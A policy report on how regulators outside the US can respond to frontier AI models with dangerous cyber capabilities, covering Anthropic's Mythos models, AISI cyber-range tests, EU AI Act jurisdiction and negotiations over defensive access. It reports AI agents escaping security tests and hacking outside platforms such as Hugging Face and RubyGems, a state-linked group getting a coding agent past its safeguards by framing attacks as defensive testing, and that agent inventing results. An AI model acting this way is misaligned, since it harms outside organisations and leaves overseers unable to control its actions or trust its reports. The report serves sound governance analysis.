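# What foreign regulators can do about dangerous AI capabilities held abroad

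## What is the problem when a dangerous AI capability is held in another country?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest current level of general capability. It can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, because its developer trained it on very large amounts of data instead of programming it for one task. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. People in every other country use these models or are harmed when others misuse them, but the authorities that have to protect those people have no direct power over the companies. A foreign regulator is a public authority outside the developer's home state, which is the state where the developer is based.

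Cost explains much of why frontier AI development is concentrated in so few countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. France and Canada come closest to being exceptions because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both companies below the frontier on estimated computing power. All twenty jurisdictions in that study, including the European Union, have to govern models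 from companies that they can neither license nor tax.

A capability with ordinary uses becomes dangerous when it can also do serious harm at scale. Software security is the plainest example, because a programmer who reads code well enough to repair it can often read it well enough to break in. Security researchers call a flaw in software a vulnerability, a working method of using it an exploit, and a flaw unknown to the software's makers a zero-day. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either find zero-days and build working exploits for them across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Biology raises a similar worry. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new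 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The cyber case is more pressing for a foreign regulator because an attack over a network can cross a border without moving people or goods.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. Its launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the general-purpose model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

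Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They placed a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work unaided. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

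Earlier models could already find software flaws but could seldom exploit them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to make the components of an attack and then join them into a complete one. Nobody had trained it specifically to do so. The skill came with general improvement in coding and reasoning, so other developers pursuing the same improvement should expect their models to gain it too, whether they want it or not. A model that can find and exploit serious flaws largely by itself is now called a Mythos-class model.

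Anthropic chose structured access, the release of a model only to approved users on set conditions, because it was concerned about the short term. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, but they feared that attackers might gain more during the transition. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so general release would have given everyone the model while nearly all of those vulnerabilities had yet to be fully patched.

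Anthropic first gave the model to eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials. There is a good case for this choice, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects users everywhere, but such repairs do less for a bank in Frankfurt with decades of its own code. Two weeks after the launch, Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain reported in *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* that several American banks had the model while European and British banks were still waiting. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank,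 called for all institutions to have it. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

### What the models could do by December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a British government department, tests models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results as of April. AISI asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert twenty hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so. But the network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

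It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a model started on a machine with a network connection but no login details for the range's systems. It was told to gain administrative control of the research department's computers and had to work out how.

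AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as twelve out of twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven out of eleven for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

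The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the runs do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Zorz adds that no security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion, that one of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off, and that a router error let the models reach protected internal services sooner than the designers had intended. A bank whose staff watch the network at night is a harder target than Zero Energy. However, AISI noted that the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human directing them. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. The NCSC responded with a blog post addressed to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*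 (2026).

After a few days of limited release, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to paying ChatGPT users and software developers, rather than restricting it to partners. So within eight months of the Mythos launch, the main barrier between the public and a Mythos-class capability had become the safeguards that a company in San Francisco builds into its product. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it, so the British government could learn what was coming. But AISI had no power to approve or block the launch. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample also lacks the power to act on its findings.

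### How the harm crosses the border

The most familiar danger is that attackers use the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The agent also invented results, which the human operators had to check. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and attributes much of it to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. So far attackers have used AI mainly to exploit long-neglected weaknesses faster,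 but the December test suggests that better-maintained networks may soon be vulnerable too.

Harm can occur even without an attacker. A developer's own agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can go beyond the limits set for them. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A foreign regulator has no say in how a company isolates its experiments, even though the systems affected may be in the regulator's own country.

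A model can also leave its developer's control altogether. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are a computer file that a thief can copy or the developer can publish. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall published weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that no company monitors the use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and scheduled its weights for publication that month. In British and American government tests summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one. It did much worse at building exploits, and never achieved the most severe kind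 in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in twenty on average. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and it has since found narrower gaps. The Decoder, reporting on later AISI tests, put the lag at about four months overall and seven on the simulated network attack. Restricting a model at home therefore gives other countries some time, probably months rather than years.

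Another danger is that a country comes to rely on a foreign model and then loses access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a future risk, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, but they expect it to grow as defenders come to depend on AI. The risk also complicates what a regulator should ask for, since the same official may want a model limited to a few users to keep it from attackers, but also want a firm promise of supply.

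### Making a rule and making someone obey it

Under international law, jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make a rule that covers some conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make someone obey it, by inspecting premises, seizing property or arresting people. Both start from territoriality, the principle that a state governs what happens on its own soil, but territory limits the power to enforce much more strictly. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but the court left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad.

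The effects doctrine relies on that freedom to let a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. The classic statement of the doctrine comes from an American appeals court in 1945, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa. Foreign companies had agreed abroad to limit their output, and the court held that American competition law covered such agreements if the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them.

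Suppose an American developer offers a Mythos-class model only to approved American users, and has no office, customers or servers in a certain small country. That country's banks run the same operating systems as banks everywhere, so the model can find flaws in those systems, and a criminal in a third country who gains access to an approved user's account can exploit them. The small country's regulator has full power over its banks, so it can order them to patch their systems and punish them if they refuse. The country's criminal law also covers the attack, because the damage happens there, but the police still have to catch the attacker.

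The regulator's claim over the developer is far weaker. The regulator could invoke the effects doctrine and write a rule that anyone who supplies such a model must check who uses it. A lawyer for the developer would reply that the aluminium companies meant to affect American trade, whereas this company meant no harm to anyone's banks and the loss came about only through a stranger's crime. Even if the regulator won that argument, it could not send inspectors to California or seize a server there, and American courts do not ordinarily collect another government's fines. If the developer sold in the regulator's country, the regulator could act against its local subsidiary or revenue, or forbid customers to buy from it. Under the EU's AI Act, a model developer's duties usually begin when it places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU. A developer that keeps its model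 at home out of caution therefore leaves the foreign regulator with less power over it, while banks in the regulator's country remain exposed.

Such a regulator can still try to:

- apply its own AI law to the developer, as far as it can enforce that law;
- ask for access to the model, so that defenders in its country can find weaknesses before attackers do;
- require its banks and utilities to withstand disruption and recover from it, whatever the source;
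- work through the suppliers and customers that connect the developer to its own market;
- bargain with the home government, alone or together with other states.

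## How far can a country's own AI law reach a developer abroad?

The EU's AI Act is the main test of this option because it puts duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, wherever they are based. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many other products, so every frontier model qualifies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

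### From supplying a model to owing a duty

The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Article 2). Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that under the Act's definitions a provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. An American company that sells Europeans access to a model running in Virginia has therefore placed it on the EU market, even though the model never leaves the United States.

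Article 2 also excludes from the Act any research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. It excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A model used for research, development or prototyping before its release does not yet count as a general-purpose model.

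A covered developer's duties depend on how capable its model is. For example, every provider must publish a summary of its training data, but heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, security or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticises such thresholds because a developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation when the model is run. The Commission can designate other models under Article 52. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes one route to designation, in which a majority of the AI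 Office's panel of outside scientists votes to send the Office an alert.

Under Article 55, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For a Mythos-class model, this means the developer must assess how criminals might use it to attack European networks and take steps to reduce that risk. Most large developers show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

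Article 54 also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. This gives the AI Office a contact in Europe, but the developer still holds the model and most of the money. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, suggests that the requirement may achieve little once a developer has published a model's weights. Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours, yet anyone could still download the model.

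### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it can request information about a model and access to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Ultimately it can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (€600 million on a turnover of €20 billion), or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives €15 million as the alternative ceiling, which matters mainly for smaller companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedural rules, in force since 10 August, on how a developer must give the Commission's evaluators access to a model and how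 it can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for AI developers, so it sees enforcement from their side. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than thirty companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a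 second one and then fine the company for not answering.

In October the requests became tied to particular incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of that report, both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in a speech in Dublin without naming the companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman had already raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine.

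The European Commission may also lack the staff to use its stronger powers well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The Commission acknowledges that most leading outside evaluators are based outside the EU, and it does not plan to have a European evaluation capacity until 2027. AISI, which has more experience, needed five months to build one hard cyber range. The Commission can therefore demand access to a Mythos-class model before it can test one well. Whether it would risk a dispute with Washington over a large fine is as much a political question as a legal one.

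### A model sold in Europe, and one never offered there

The law is easiest to enforce when a model is sold in the EU, because every step in the chain applies and the developer has customers and revenue that it wants to keep. The Commission could use that leverage to get changes to the product. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who suggests that required measures might include restrictions on internet access until the developer has dealt with a safety problem.

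But a recall covers only the EU market. The developer could withdraw the model from Europe and go on selling it elsewhere, and an attacker in a third country could still use it against a European hospital. Pandit adds that a company can tell regulators it has shut down one model and moved to another. The power to close the market works by threatening the developer's income, so it protects Europeans from foreign misuse only if the developer would rather make the model safer everywhere than lose European customers.

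The Act hardly applies to a model that its developer never offers in Europe, even if somebody uses it to attack European networks. The provision closest to the effects doctrine is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers and users of an AI system when its output "is used in the Union". Attack code running inside a Frankfurt bank is arguably such an output, but the provision covers AI systems, the finished products built around a model, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market. The Act's preamble also refers to output intended for use in the EU, and a developer that has kept its model out of Europe does not intend its output to be used there.

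### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. The most capable model may therefore be one that no customer has seen. Someone could still steal it, or it could act on outside systems by itself. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU AI Act has no such clause. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and sets out arguments on each side.

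The case against covering a company's own use of its general-purpose models starts from a difference in wording. Article 2 applies to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, and putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Legislators could have added "putting into service" if they had wanted to cover a company's own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. Under it, the duties begin once a model is on the market, and they do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

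One reply is that "commercial activity" does not have to involve a sale. Another EU regulation applies the phrase to goods that a trader uses in its own business, and the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

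Pistillo is more persuaded by an argument from Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A bare model can do little, so a company that wants one to write code or run experiments has to give it tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones.

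An opponent could challenge the argument from Recital 97 because EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override it. Pistillo relies on the same rule to reject a broad research exemption that another recital seems to offer. Recital 97 also contains the exemption for purely internal processes, so the Commission would have to show that a given use was essential to a product. It could probably show this for a model that writes the code of a commercial service, but less easily for one that only answers employees' questions.

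A developer might also claim the exclusion for scientific research. The Act distinguishes such research from product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research uses small quantities under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research serves to develop or improve a product. By analogy, researchers who train a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour are doing scientific research, while a company that uses a model to improve its training process is doing product-oriented research. The analogy is imperfect because scientific research can be very large in scale, as with CERN's particle accelerator, and a discovery made out of curiosity may soon shape a commercial model.

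Even the broad reading needs some link to the EU. Pistillo's arguments depend on a company using the system there, having staff there who use it, or sending its output there. The Commission could therefore argue that the law covers an American developer whose engineers in Paris work with an unreleased model. It would have very little basis for that argument if the developer kept the model and all its output in California, however dangerous the model was.

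### Duties before release, and agents that escape

A separate dispute concerns when the duties on advanced models begin if the developer does intend to sell the model. The Commission told Soares that they apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This seems to contradict Recital 97, under which the duties begin at release, but the two positions can be compatible. A developer that puts a model on the market must be able to show that it assessed the risks during training, and the Code of Practice commits its signatories to continue development only while those risks are acceptable. Before release, though, the Commission has no product to restrict, and if the developer never releases the model, the duties may never take effect.

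The incidents of summer 2026 fell into this gap. In one of them, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a worldwide platform for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny cites two views, reported by Euronews, on whether the Act applies in such cases. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing, and that calling an escaped agent a product put into service was "a bit of a stretch". An anonymous Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

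The official applies the effects doctrine to a statute built on a different principle. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, which starts from a product being placed on the market or put into service. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effect on the EU market, but that effect does not determine which companies the Act covers. The exception for real-world testing does little to help the Commission, because OpenAI meant to keep this test isolated. On the text alone, Scannell has the better argument.

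The Commission can also reach OpenAI and Anthropic through the other models they already sell in Europe. Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. The AI Office can ask whether they keep those commitments without claiming authority over the test itself. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of shared software. A developer with no products in the EU would not have to file such a report.

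### Can granting access create legal exposure?

Suppose a developer keeps a Mythos-class model out of Europe but lets an EU agency and three European banks try it for free. Free supply can still count as making a model available, so the outcome depends on what the recipients do with it. If the agency studies how dangerous the model is, the developer can fairly call that testing before release. If the banks spend months running it on their own software to find and repair flaws, they are using it, and the developer has arguably supplied it in the course of its business. Article 55 would then apply, along with the duty to appoint a representative and the risk of a fine.

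A cautious company might conclude that refusing European defenders access is safer than granting it. The law would then discourage the access those defenders want and impose the fewest duties on developers that share nothing. This concern rests on the wording of the definition, and no court has ruled on it.

The prospect of coming under EU law by offering access to a model probably matters less to the largest developers than to others. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, although the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. Companies that already sell in Europe have lawyers, representatives and reporting procedures in place, so another covered model means more work under familiar rules. A developer with no European business would become subject to a new regulator because it had offered access as a favour.

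The European Commission could reduce the problem with little extra work through the guidance it is preparing on structured access, which will add no obligations for developers. The guidance could explain how the AI Office will treat a model supplied only for testing or defence, though it cannot change a definition in the Act. A developer could then judge its legal exposure before agreeing to supply a model.

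### What other countries have enacted

These problems do not yet arise in most other countries. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, official guidance, strategies and legislative proposals of their twenty jurisdictions and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded that as a finding. People who knew each jurisdiction helped check the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

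Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. That percentage counts a minor reporting rule the same as a power to ban a product, so it shows how many provisions are binding better than how strong they are. More importantly, none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Binding duties tend to fall on businesses that use, buy or distribute AI, because regulators already supervised those businesses for other reasons.

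The study also found that prohibitions address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities. A regulator enforcing a rule on use usually has to wait for misuse before it can act. Most of these regulators currently have no binding rule on building a dangerous model that they could try to enforce abroad. This may change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample.

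### Would one market's rules change the model everywhere?

A country without such a law might still benefit if developers met the EU's requirements by changing their models for everyone. Something similar happened with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to maintain a weaker version for other markets. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that AI will be different, because a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply full risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers. Producing two sets of paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models if European rules require changes to the model itself and come early enough to influence its design.

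In reply, Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model throughout. Making a separate model for each market would be costly, so for the companies that sign the Code, it becomes their minimum safety standard worldwide.

Each argument holds for some duties. A developer cannot easily limit protection against theft to Europe, because a thief who copies the weights from any server has the whole model. The results of an evaluation also apply in every country. But many safeguards against cyber misuse, such as identity checks, monitoring and filters on requests, operate outside the model, and a developer can vary them by customer. AISI tested OpenAI's latest models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so at least some of these protections can be separated from the model. A regulator in Kenya or Chile may therefore benefit, without passing any law, from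 the security and testing that the EU requires. But it cannot count on these safeguards, and attackers may be using the model from a country where the developer has left them weak.

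## How do foreign authorities ask for defensive access, and what do they get?

AI law applies mainly to models that developers sell in the regulator's market. When a developer withholds a model, a foreign authority can still make a defensive access request, asking for itself or the firms it supervises to be allowed to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own country's systems. The developer can normally refuse, and its home government may be able to refuse on its behalf.

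### Who asks, whom they ask and what they want

A bank wants to run the model on its own software, much of which nobody outside the bank has seen. A financial supervisor wants its banks to be able to do that, and wants to know how bad an attack could be. A cyber agency such as the EU's ENISA wants to warn operators in every sector and coordinate repairs. A ministry, or in the EU the Commission, often negotiates for the others. Access for one of these bodies may do little for another, since a login for ENISA does not let a bank in Frankfurt scan its payment system.

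Foreign authorities also have to decide whom to ask. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, saw early that the developer might not be free to grant access. Canepa reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* that on 29 April Theurer urged the Commission and European governments to approach Anthropic "or rather the United States". By July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

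"Access" can mean several arrangements, and they differ greatly in what a defender can do with them.

| What the authority or firm receives | What it can do | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A briefing from the developer | Judge how urgent the threat is and warn operators | Check the developer's account |
| Results from an outside tester | Compare the model with others on a known task | Learn which flaws its own systems have |
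| Supervised use | Try the model on agreed systems under the developer's controls | Choose targets and timing freely |
| Full use | Scan its own systems again whenever they change | Repair everything the model finds |
| Reports or fixes for flaws already found | Patch without touching the model | Cover software that nobody has examined |

Reports of known flaws carry the least risk of misuse because the recipient never operates the model. Even so, ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the EU's limited progress in getting details of the vulnerabilities the model could reveal.

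### How the EU waited five months

Theurer told Canepa that German banks understood the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses Mythos would find. Theurer also warned that firms without the technology might come to depend on state help.

The European Commission was soon in talks with Anthropic, but after four or five meetings it still had no access by 11 May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The US government opposed wider distribution at the time because of security concerns. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, applied some pressure by saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse quotes that remark but describes a calmer tone among the officials who spoke at a European Parliament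 hearing on 6 May. Anthropic did not attend the hearing, citing short notice.

Commission officials then went to San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that they were due there on 28 May to learn about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

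Anthropic's offer to ENISA was only an invitation. According to Digital Watch, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks, who said the priority was now to agree on terms and conditions. Then, in June, the American export order stopped all foreign use. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, and on 1 July the Commission stated that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission promised to "intensify" its discussions with the company.

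Press reports from that summer conflict over when ENISA gained access. On 7 July, Euronews (2026) reported that European authorities and ENISA had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing. The Commission had denied this six days earlier, and it did not confirm access until 10 September, when Regnier said that ENISA had received Mythos 5 "and is now testing it". Mythos 5 was a successor to the April model, which Anthropic had given to approved partners since June. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), which includes Regnier's statement, reports that Brussels had been negotiating until then. On the official record, ENISA had an offer but no working model in July. Euronews most likely counted the invitation to join the programme as access.

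ENISA gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, notes that European officials could now examine the model themselves rather than rely solely on Anthropic's assessments. Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not receive it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

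ENISA began its tests five months after the Mythos launch. Because open-weight models were only months behind the frontier, defenders had already lost much of their head start.

No public account establishes how much each cause contributed to the delay. The export order explains part of it, but the Commission did not confirm access until ten weeks after the order ended. Techzine notes that after 30 June Washington at first allowed only approved American organisations to use Mythos 5, and the two sides had argued for months about the nature and scope of ENISA's access. The AI Office's new powers may also have helped, since access followed within six weeks of their start on 2 August. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and there is no sign that it invoked those powers, which would let the AI Office evaluate a model but would not give European banks any right to use it.

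### Britain had the tests but its banks did not have the model

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but British banks did not get that early access.

On 22 April, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared" for the risks from frontier AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group could judge its members' plans for handling an attack, but most members did not have Mythos and so could not know which flaws an attacker using it would find. Theurer described the same problem in Germany a week later.

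Anthropic seems to have wanted to help. IT Brief UK reports that Pip White, its head of UK and Europe, said British banks would soon be able to test Mythos under strict controls. Six weeks after the model first caused concern, the banks still could not test it. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the company was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

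Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank who advises the finance ministry on AI, said that by mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, and that most of those were the British operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The head of one of the largest British banks said that the big lenders had no date for receiving it. Two banks with the same customers and the same supervisor could thus have had different defences because one had an American parent company. Anthropic told Seers that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further expansion with the American government.

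In September AISI began to lose its own access. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic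 To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

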